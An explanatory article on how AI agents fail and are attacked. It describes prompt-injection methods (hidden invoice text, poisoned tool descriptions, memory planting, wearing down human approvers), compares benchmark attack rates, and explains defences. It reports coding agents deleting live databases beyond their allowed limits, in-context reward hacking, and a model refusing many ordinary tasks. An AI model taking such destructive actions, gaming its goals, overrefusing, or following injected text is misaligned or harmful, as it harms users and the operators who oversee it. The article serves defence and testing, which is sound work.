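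MAST sorts 14 failure modes into three categories. System design issues include unclear roles and missing stop conditions. "Inter-agent misalignment" means that agents lose information between them or work from conflicting assumptions, and does not imply that they have unwanted aims. Verification failures include stopping too early and accepting a bad result. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites strong agreement between the human annotators (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). In one breakdown it gives, about 42% of failures are in specification and system design, 37% are between agents, and the rest are in verification.

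The 42% includes needlessly repeated steps and lost conversation history, which a better model might avoid, so it does not measure bad specifications alone. But Cemri and colleagues did not expect better models to remove all the failures. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they compare the teams to human organisations, which can fail because of bad structure even when their members are capable.

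Adding an agent to check the others does not reliably solve this. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Most of the problems arose in correcting errors and reaching a decision, and many failures emerged only after the agents had seen one another's answers. A builder who adds a checking agent should therefore test whether it turns wrong answers into right ones. Teams whose agents have different owners can also fail in ways that MAST does not cover. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures that arise only when agents keep private information and answer to different people.

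### Harm from harmless requests

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents can do harm when the user's request is innocent. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a set of 300 handwritten tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. In 159 tasks, the agent encounters a danger such as a phishing site, a scam email or a false pop-up. In the other 141, the agent's own work does the damage, for example when it forwards a document containing passwords to someone outside the company. The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run did harm.

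On that count, Claude 4.5 Opus did harm in 48.0% of all tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 73.0%. On the 141 tasks where the agent's own work does the damage, the rates were 40.4% and 62.4%, while the open-source models tested on their own all reached at least 90%. Opus did harm in all three runs on 89 of the 300 tasks, or 30%. Newer models have since replaced both Claude models.

These are not rates of design flaws, because many of the tasks are closer to attacks. Somebody has to set up a phishing site, for example, and some of the 141 involve malicious scripts. The forwarded passwords are a better example of a design flaw, since a builder could have prevented the leak by checking attachments before they left the company.

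When the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step, and they rarely reassessed the task once they had started. A safety check therefore has to run before each consequential action, not only at the start. When GPT-5 planned the job and passed subtasks to Sonnet, the overall rate of harm rose from 73.0% to 92.7%. Ding and colleagues then took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone, and replaced the user's request with the planner's list of subtasks. Harm rose from 27.9% to 79.1%, apparently because the list left out the context that would have revealed the danger.

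In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) came closer to a pure test of design flaws. They took 40 desktop tasks that an agent could already complete, left the instructions unchanged, and altered the files or settings to make 45 new tasks. Each had a safe solution and a tempting harmful one. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that now also holds entries from other sites, which the agent should keep. A program then checks that the agent has done the task and left everything else intact.

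The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed all 45 tasks but did damage in 17 of them (37.8%). It did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something. Because the agent could complete the original tasks, the changed surroundings must have triggered most of the failures, as the second account did for the invoice agent. The wholesaler can use the same method by adding a sister company to a test register, leaving the invoice unchanged, and checking where the money goes.

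Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also had a second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, review each action before it took effect. Damaging runs fell from 17 to 15, and safe ones stayed at 28. The reviewer made one damaging run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. Changes this small could be due to chance. The reviewer had judged 79.9% of 324 separate actions correctly, but all the tested reviewers did much worse on actions from the altered tasks. For a hazard that the builder already knows about, a fixed rule in the harness is safer than a second model's review.

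### Over-optimising during a task

An agent that sees a score after each attempt can become more harmful in the course of one job. This is in-context reward hacking: the agent adapts to feedback in its prompt, without any retraining, and does better on its stated goal while becoming less safe. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, express it as two conditions:

*R*ₕ(*u*, *τ*ₜ) > *R*ₕ(*u*, *τ*₁) and *R*ₛ(*u*, *τ*ₜ) < *R*ₛ(*u*, *τ*₁)

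Here *u* is the user's instruction and *τ*ₜ is the record of actions and observations up to step *t*. *R*ₕ is a human rating of helpfulness and *R*ₛ a human rating of safety. In earlier work, GPT-4 was asked to make tweets more engaging and gradually made them more toxic. Similarly, an invoice agent told to reduce the number of overdue invoices might pay disputed ones, since each payment lowers the count.

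One remedy, LLM-based Constraint Optimization (LCO), has two parts. Before the task, the model writes three to five safety constraints that the user left out, and the system adds them to the instruction. During the task, the model proposes several actions, combines the better ones and varies the worse ones. A judge model then chooses the action that best balances safety and effectiveness, and the agent stops if every option breaks a constraint.

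With GPT-4, LCO cut the share of tweet runs with growing toxicity from 76.00% to 36.73%. In a separate set of simulated tool tasks, unsafe behaviour fell from 22.22% to 6.99%, and the helpfulness score dropped slightly, from 7.57 to 7.28. A simpler method may sometimes be enough, since with GPT-3.5 a prompt that put safety first matched LCO's 6.99% rate of unsafe behaviour and scored higher on helpfulness. Wan and colleagues also report two different rates for LCO with GPT-3.5, 6.99% and 2.08%, so small differences in their results deserve little weight. All the tested models are old, and the extra proposals add to the cost of each step.

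Wan and colleagues attribute the behaviour to instructions that omit safety requirements, which would make it a design flaw. Others would call it misalignment, because recognising a tweet as abusive and writing it anyway is specification gaming. An operator can test this by adding the missing constraint and running the task again. If the behaviour stops, the clearer specification is an adequate repair for that agent, although the developer may still want to correct the tendency in the model. If the model understands the constraint and breaks it, the problem is misalignment.

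### A database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The main account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who also published the agent's explanation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and that a single call to the cloud provider Railway deleted the database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

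The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential did not match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. According to the agent's reply, which Crane published and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* quotes, it guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, without checking whether the live system used the same volume or asking anyone. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but the guess and the missing check are consistent with the rest of Crane's account.

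Several design flaws turned that error into an outage. SmarterX reports that the agent found an access key in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the key for a small job, but it carried permissions for the whole account. Railway's system required no confirmation and did not check whether the data was live. The backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. If the key had been limited to the test environment, the same guess would probably have produced an error message. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* credits the company's survival to a copy that Railway kept where the agent could not access it.

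The agent also said that it had broken its own rules. If its instructions forbade unapproved deletions, the case may involve misalignment as well as a mistake, but this is hard to determine without the full record of the run. The key's excessive permissions and the badly placed backups need fixing either way. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar loss earlier that year, when the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) adds that the agent ran destructive commands during a server migration and that the backups were also lost.

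### What each repair fixes and costs

Six repairs cover most of the flaws above. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Requiring a person's approval and separating untrusted text from instructions can also limit the damage from design flaws, though builders mostly adopt these measures to defend against attackers.

| Repair | What it fixes | What it costs | How its failure shows |
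|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Harmful actions that the task never requires | Time to set up and revise permissions | A test deletion outside the task succeeds, or normal work meets "access denied" |
| Typed tool inputs | Missing, malformed or ambiguous values | Code for each tool, and upkeep as formats change | Valid but wrong values pass, or the agent keeps resubmitting rejected ones |
| Reversible actions | Lasting damage from errors that other controls miss | Storage, and delays before changes become final | A practice restore fails, or the chance to undo expires before anyone notices |
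| Spending and step limits | Endless loops and very large single losses | Some long but legitimate jobs stop halfway | Charges continue past the limit, or many jobs end exactly at it |
| Clearer specifications | Missing or ambiguous rules | Staff time, and upkeep as the business changes | The agent follows the rule and the result is still wrong |
| A more capable model | Misreadings, weak reasoning and missed warnings | Often higher fees, and a full round of new tests | The same failure returns with the new model |

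With typed inputs, the harness accepts a tool call only if each field holds the right kind of value. This addresses the frequent format mismatches that Shah, Morovati and colleagues found. It does not prevent a payment to the sister company if the payment tool asks only for an account number, since both companies' account numbers are valid. The tool should also require the supplier's registration number, which the harness can compare with the register.

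How much to spend depends partly on whether anyone can undo the harm. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reserves its highest risk tier for irreversible harm and places managing financial accounts one tier below, as significant but recoverable. That tier may be too low for payments, because a bank cannot always retrieve a completed transfer. The wholesaler could hold each first payment to a new account for a day, but it would then pay some suppliers late.

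Switching to a more capable model is the easiest repair, but its effects are the hardest to predict. In OS-BLIND, Opus fell for 44% of the false pop-ups and Sonnet for 94%, so better reasoning helped. But on tasks involving risky financial websites, Opus did slightly worse than Sonnet, at 80% compared with 75%. Among the open-source models, larger ones tended to do more harm because they were better at finishing the harmful task. If the register does not record who owns an account, even an excellent model has to guess or request that information.

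## Testing how often attacks succeed

Testers can find design flaws by giving an agent ordinary requests. Testing for attacks also requires someone to play the attacker, who chooses what the agent reads and can try again after a failure. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their aim. Counting attempts can give a very different rate from counting tasks for the same agent, and either rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many attempts the attacker had.

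### How a line in an invoice becomes a payment

An indirect prompt injection works in three steps. First, the wholesaler's agent reads the doctored invoice. The harness extracts the text, including tiny print that a clerk would overlook, and adds it to the prompt. Nothing has gone wrong yet, since reading invoices is the agent's job.

The model then treats the tiny print as an instruction and proposes a call to the tool that changes account numbers in the register. This happens because the model receives the invoice and the operator's rules as one body of text. The harness can label the invoice as untrusted, but the model respects such labels only because it was trained to, and it sometimes fails to.

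Finally, the harness confirms that the agent may edit the register and carries out the call with the wholesaler's authority, so the fraudster never needs a password.

The hidden text doesn't have to contain a command. The doctored invoice only makes false statements about the supplier's bank and the phone call, and the attack works because the agent applies its own rules to those statements. A tester who tries only direct commands will miss attacks like this.

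The attacker also doesn't have to pick a victim. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (its report on how it tested the model), Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them.

### Seven classes from Microsoft's red team

Attackers can also reach agents through channels other than email. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven classes of failure to a list published in April 2025 by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The first list was mostly a forecast, while the additions draw on a year of attacks on agents already in use.

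| Class | What the attacker does | How it might look at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Plants instructions in a component that the builder installs | A free invoice-reading plugin comes with text about where to send payments |
| Goal hijacking | Words a new goal so that it looks like part of the task | A note presents a change of account as a routine step in paying |
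| Inter-agent trust escalation | Has one agent claim an identity or permission that another accepts unchecked | The agent that reads invoices claims approval from the head of finance |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Hides instructions in what the agent sees on a screen | A scanned invoice has text too small for a clerk to read |
| Session context contamination | Supplies false information early to bias later steps | A morning email reports a bank merger, and the invoice follows in the afternoon |
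| MCP and plugin abuse | Exploits the connection between the model and its tools | The description of a currency converter includes rules for the payment tool |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | Gets the agent to reveal its tools, prompt structure or approval rules | A "supplier" asks which changes need a clerk's approval, and the agent answers |

One attack can fall into several of these classes, so a tester should use them as a list of things to try and not add up results across classes.

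Memory was already on the 2025 list. When an agent keeps notes between jobs, an injected email can plant a false note that the agent may retrieve weeks later and treat as its own. By then the email is no longer in the prompt, so a filter that inspects incoming mail has nothing to catch. The attacker needs to succeed only once, because the agent carries the note into later sessions. Microsoft's team often saw memory attacks combined with injection through outside content. A test of memory therefore has to run across at least two sessions, with the note planted in one and its effect measured in another. Session context contamination works similarly within a single session, and the team found it hard to detect because no single step looks wrong.

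A tool description enters the prompt with the operator's own material, often before any task begins. This gives the model more reason to follow the description than text in a stranger's email, and the description can affect every job the agent does. A scanner for malicious code may miss the attack because the harmful part is written in plain language. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software, and a malicious MCP server can override the behaviour of a trusted one. Auditors found 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026. Some were credential stealers disguised as trading bots. A builder should repeat the attack tests whenever an outside supplier changes a tool's description, even if the code stays the same.

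When the attack comes through another agent, the receiving agent may never see the original email. It gets an ordinary-looking request from an agent it works with, without the odd wording or unknown sender that might have revealed the fraud. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related test, in which an agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. The older GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%, while GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. The messages also came from strangers, and an agent might trust a member of its own team more.

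Agents that work from screenshots can read instructions that never pass through the harness as text. An attacker can make these instructions too small for a human to notice or put them outside the visible part of the page, so a person watching the same screen would have no warning.

The red team often learned an agent's tools and approval rules by asking it, and many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on such details. It is therefore safer, when designing a test, to assume that the attacker knows them. The team exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. It wore reviewers down with requests, or divided a harmful action into steps too small for any one of them to seem worth checking. A test that stops when the agent asks for confirmation, as the one by Zhou and colleagues did, can therefore miss a successful attack. A stricter test would continue with a simulated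 reviewer who approves the request without reading it.

### A test for the invoice agent

A test has five steps:

1. State the attacker's aim and access.
2. Choose the tasks.
3. Run each task with and without the attack.
4. Score the harm and the lost usefulness.
5. Let the attacker revise the attack and try again.

For the invoice agent, the attacker's aim might be to get a payment sent to an account they control. The attacker can email the accounts department and knows the agent's tools, but cannot log in. Changing the attacker's aim or capabilities changes the result. An attacker who only wants to see other suppliers' bank details needs the agent to send one email. An attacker who can edit a plugin does not need to email the department.

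The tasks should be ones the agent really does, such as paying a regular supplier, handling a first invoice, and recording a genuine change of bank. The change of bank is important because a fraudster will imitate it. Each task runs against a test register and a dummy bank.

The clean run uses the same invoice without the attacker's text. If the agent pays the wrong account in that run too, the tester has found a design flaw and should not count the attacked run as a successful attack. The tester needs to run both versions many times, as in tests for design flaws. Showing with 95% confidence that an attack works less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes.

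The tester should score harm from the register and the bank's orders, because an agent can write that it ignored a suspicious note even though it changed the account. The tester should score usefulness separately. Reco, a security vendor, gave Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. Opus more often declined and explained what it had noticed. An invoice agent that returned nothing would stop the fraud but leave the supplier unpaid, which is the second loss on the wholesaler's list. To show that loss, the tester can report the share of genuine invoices that the agent pays correctly, with and without an attack present.

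In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to revise the attack. In a simple version, a person or an attacking model reads the agent's reply after each failure and rewrites the note. Anthropic warns that testing with a fixed collection of known attacks can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist every pattern in the collection but fail against a new one. Fixed attacks are still useful for checking that an update has not brought back an old weakness. The tester should set the number of attempts in advance and report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded.

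### The arithmetic of trying again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail. With a success rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At 0.1%, the chance is about 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Sending a thousand emails costs a fraudster almost nothing, so even a 0.1% success rate may not be negligible.

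Independence fails when some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios. In ten of them each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and in the other 90 no attempt ever works. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts per scenario will produce at least one success in about 63 scenarios. In fact, attacks will succeed in nearly all of the ten vulnerable scenarios and no others. As long as attempts within each scenario are independent, differences between scenarios can only make the true share of scenarios with a successful attack lower than the formula predicts.

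Published results follow this pattern. The table compares measured rates for repeated attempts with rates calculated from the single-attempt rate using the formula. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's September card.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Measured after repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
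|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen-based agent without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding agent under adaptive attack | 0.3% | 7 of 40 scenarios after 200 | 18 of 40 |

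The formula's estimate is close for a few attempts but much too high for many attempts. This is only limited reassurance for the wholesaler, because an operator whose agent is among the vulnerable minority will lose money after a few attempts, and the average does not show which operators have vulnerable agents.

The formula gives too low an answer when an attacker learns from failed attempts. If the attacker learns from the first 20 failures that the agent refers new accounts to a clerk, the next attempt can target an existing account and may be far more likely to succeed than the first. Resending the same text adds little to the chance of success, because a model that has ignored a note once will probably ignore it again. Every failed attempt also gives the operator another chance to notice the attack.

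Attack outcomes are also correlated across victims. If a thousand companies run the same agent, an attack that works on one is likely to work on many of the others. Together, the companies might see no losses for months and then hundreds in a day, rather than small losses at a steady rate.

### The newest published rates

Many developers' system cards now include results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. According to Anthropic, the firm collected attacks from public competitions, removed duplicates and kept 1,804 that had worked well across different models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, and are designed to cause serious harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments.

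On this benchmark, an attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Fable 5.1. Most of the successes were against agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. None of the 37 scenarios includes the wholesaler's register or its rules, so the tool-use result may not apply to the invoice agent, which calls tools directly.

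OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran its own automated attacker, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. This is equivalent to an attack success rate of 0.21% per query.

A much harsher test in Anthropic's card uses Shade, a program from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and training. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Without detectors for injected text, 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. An attacker trained on Fable 5.1 might have succeeded more often.

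*FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 test by the security vendor PromptArmor, covers the newest models. PromptArmor added attacks to professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and modelled them on attacks its researchers had found in real products. Across the first 21 models tested, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from a few per cent to 91.4% for Grok 4.5.

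| Test | Model | Attack success rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | At least one success within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | At least one success within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | At least one success within 15 attempts |
| OpenAI's automated attacker | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | Queries |
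| Shade, coding, no injection detectors | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | Attempts |
| Shade, coding, no injection detectors | Claude Fable 5.1 | 31 of 40 | Scenarios, 200 attempts each |
| FrontierBreach | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% (± 2.2 points) | Test cases, *k* = 5 |
| FrontierBreach | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% (± 3.8 points) | Test cases, *k* = 5 |
| FrontierBreach | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% (± 4.2 points) | Test cases, *k* = 5 |
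| FrontierBreach | Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% (± 4.2 points) | Test cases, *k* = 5 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

### Why these figures do not make a league table

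Claude Opus 5 has a lower attack success rate than GPT-6 Astra on the Gray Swan benchmark but a higher one on FrontierBreach. Fable 5.1's results differ even more between tests. On coding tasks, 15 attempts from Gray Swan's fixed collection had a 0.3% chance of succeeding at least once, while single attempts by the trained attacker succeeded 9.26% of the time. Both results can be right because one measures resistance to a fixed set of attacks and the other measures resistance to a trained attacker.

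An attack's measured success rate depends on how a test scores repeated attempts, as well as on whether it allows one attempt or fifteen. PromptArmor, for example, labels its results *k* = 5. If a case counts as a breach when any of five tries succeeds, a score of 10% corresponds to about 2% per try, assuming the tries are independent. If the score is an average over five tries, the rate is 10% per try. Anyone comparing the score with another test's needs to know which applies.

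Safeguards also differ, even on the same benchmark, so each figure reflects both the model and its protections. Anthropic's models ran without protections specific to prompt injection but with general classifiers that block dangerous requests. In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, these classifiers intervened and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

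The choice of attacks can also favour one model. Contestants in Gray Swan's competitions tailor attacks to the models they are attacking, and those models then tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic therefore leaves out models targeted in recent competitions. In its card, the strongest model from another developer is Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, although OpenAI reported 8.5% for Astra the same month.

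A benchmark can change while keeping its name. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. In Anthropic's later card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. The increase probably reflects the newer attacks, and possibly a change in how blocked requests were treated, rather than a weaker model.

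The Decoder's headline refers to another result, in which no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios. The scenarios were not a random sample of real ones, but even if they had been, a true failure rate of about 2.3% would be consistent with that result. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 had earlier resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test, but a single attempt on a screen-based agent running the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time.

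Comparisons within one test are much more reliable than comparisons across tests. The fall from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra is good evidence that the newer model resists those attacks better. VentureBeat reports that attacks in Anthropic's browser test succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, both without safeguards. Small gaps are less conclusive. On FrontierBreach, the ranges for Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap, so the result doesn't establish which is more resistant. To decide which of two models to buy, the wholesaler would learn more by running both in its own harness, with the same tasks, attacks and limit on attempts.

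### Attacks outside the laboratory

Success rates in real use are much harder to find, because nobody counts the attempts that fail. The evidence consists of demonstrations on real products, reports about criminals and a few incidents.

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026. In one case, Manifold Security attacked Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages. The extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that a person had made the click. Another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the problem high severity, or critical if the user had set Claude to act without asking.

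The forged click sent Claude what looked like a valid request from its user, with no hidden text, and Claude carried it out. A model with a perfect score on every injection benchmark would have done the same, so testers have to attack the harness, including the buttons and messages that start a task, as well as the model.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing prompt injection tools aimed at AI agents.

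The most unusual case comes from The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), which describes how a developer's requests through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool began to fail after about an hour of normal use. Some replies contained a long block of English addressed to his AI agent. It asked for his login name, email address and public IP address, along with the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools, none of which his queries needed.

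The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. This suggested that the block came from the service itself rather than a tampered copy of the tool. The block appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. Another user of the forum where he posted could not reproduce it.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed on December 2 that it had sent such prompts. It called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and promised to stop returning them as prompts. The Hacker News notes that the developer had also received the block in reply to a single request. He sent none of the information, and no evidence has emerged that any agent did.

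Asking an agent to hand over its user's details without the user's knowledge fits the definition of an adversarial attack, whatever the company's motive. Half of the request also fits Microsoft's category of capability disclosure. The developer had good reason to trust the service for facts about his own servers, but a filter that accepted everything from a verified domain would also have let the instructions through. An operator can add this case to its tests by having a trusted tool return an error message that asks for private data.

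## Defending an agent against attacks

A builder can lower these success rates by choosing a model trained to ignore injected instructions, filtering what the agent reads and does, keeping trusted instructions apart from untrusted data, restricting what untrusted data may influence, and having a person approve risky actions. Builders tend to encounter these defences in that order because the early ones take the least work to add, but researchers have broken them most thoroughly.

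*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks designed for each one. Earlier evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers used programs that proposed attack texts, scored the results and revised the best ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. Attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the twelve. On a subset of scenarios used to compare the two methods, an automated search succeeded in 69% and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

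These conditions favoured the attacker. The programs had ample computing power, and the ones attacking filters had access to the filter's confidence score, which a fraudster usually would not have. The researchers also used different tests for different defences, so their rates cannot be used to rank the defences.

Many of the figures below come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks set in an office workspace, the chat program Slack, a bank and a travel service. Testers plant an attacker's text in the output of the agent's tools, then count successful attacks and completed tasks.

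### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

The model's developer can train it on examples in which a tool returns text containing an instruction, and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. The builder gets this protection by choosing the model.

Newer models resist far more of the known attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each model. With no other defence, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Training against injection is probably not the only reason, since the newer models differ in many other ways. A low rate can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. This may be true of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had a rate of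 2.1% but completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks.

A model that guards against attacks may also refuse legitimate tasks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when no attack was present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks, in which case it would refuse much less often in a real office.

Resistance to familiar attacks does not carry over to new ones. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, but attacks found through the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. Many successful attacks on the trained models imitated system messages. The researchers note that in earlier work on image recognition, training produced meaningful robustness only when new attacks were generated throughout the process, and only against the kinds of attack used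 in training.

### Filtering what goes in and out

A filter is usually a small classifier that checks each document before the agent reads it, or each output before it takes effect. It works with any model, and the builder can add it in an afternoon.

Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four filters they tested in more than 90% of cases, and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. The texts that succeeded often resembled routine company procedure, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate documents. The doctored invoice is hard to filter for the same reason, because real suppliers also change banks and send notes about it.

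Filters can also greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an agent running on GPT-4o completed 60.9% of AgentDojo tasks while under attack with no defence, and 32.0% with a detector. A detector that withholds a suspicious document also withholds any information in it that the agent needs for its task, so at the wholesaler, suppliers would go unpaid.

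Some checks rely on the attacker not knowing how they work. One, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, the call probably came from content the agent read and not from the user. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacking program had no information about the check, and 95% of the time when it did, because it could then write instructions that applied only in the real run.

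Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks. But an operator shouldn't rely on one to stop a fraudster who keeps rewriting the note.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

The mildest form of separation happens inside the prompt. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Neither seems to reduce task performance much. In the same GPT-4o test, the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 66.2% with spotlighting and to 69.9% with prompt sandwiching.

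Both defenses held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to as low as 1%, but the adaptive search beat each of them more than 95% of the time. The search often presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task, and reminding the model of the user's task does not protect against this.

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a stricter separation that uses two models. A privileged model can call tools but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns its results under labels such as "email summary 1". The privileged model can use these labels to pass the results along without reading them.

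*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a vulnerability that other researchers found in Willison's earlier design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can't add a step to the agent's work, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker.

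### CaMeL on the invoice agent

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") in 2025 to close this gap. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data, then tracks every piece of data through the plan.

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay the day's invoices. The privileged model sees that request and the descriptions of the tools, but no invoice. It writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

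```
for invoice in unread_invoices():
    details = quarantined_model(invoice, ["registration_number", "amount"])
    account = look_up_account(details.registration_number)
    submit_payment(account, details.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program. When it reaches the doctored invoice, the quarantined model reads the tiny print about the new bank and the phone call, but it can only fill in two fields. No line of the program edits the register or marks an account as verified, so the tiny print cannot cause either.

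The fraudster might still get a false amount or another firm's registration number into those fields. CaMeL therefore attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. In the program above, `account` counts as tainted by the invoice even though the number comes from the register, because the invoice determined which entry the agent looked up.

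Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that inspects the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". In Willison's example, the agent may email a trusted address without asking the user, but must ask before emailing any other address.

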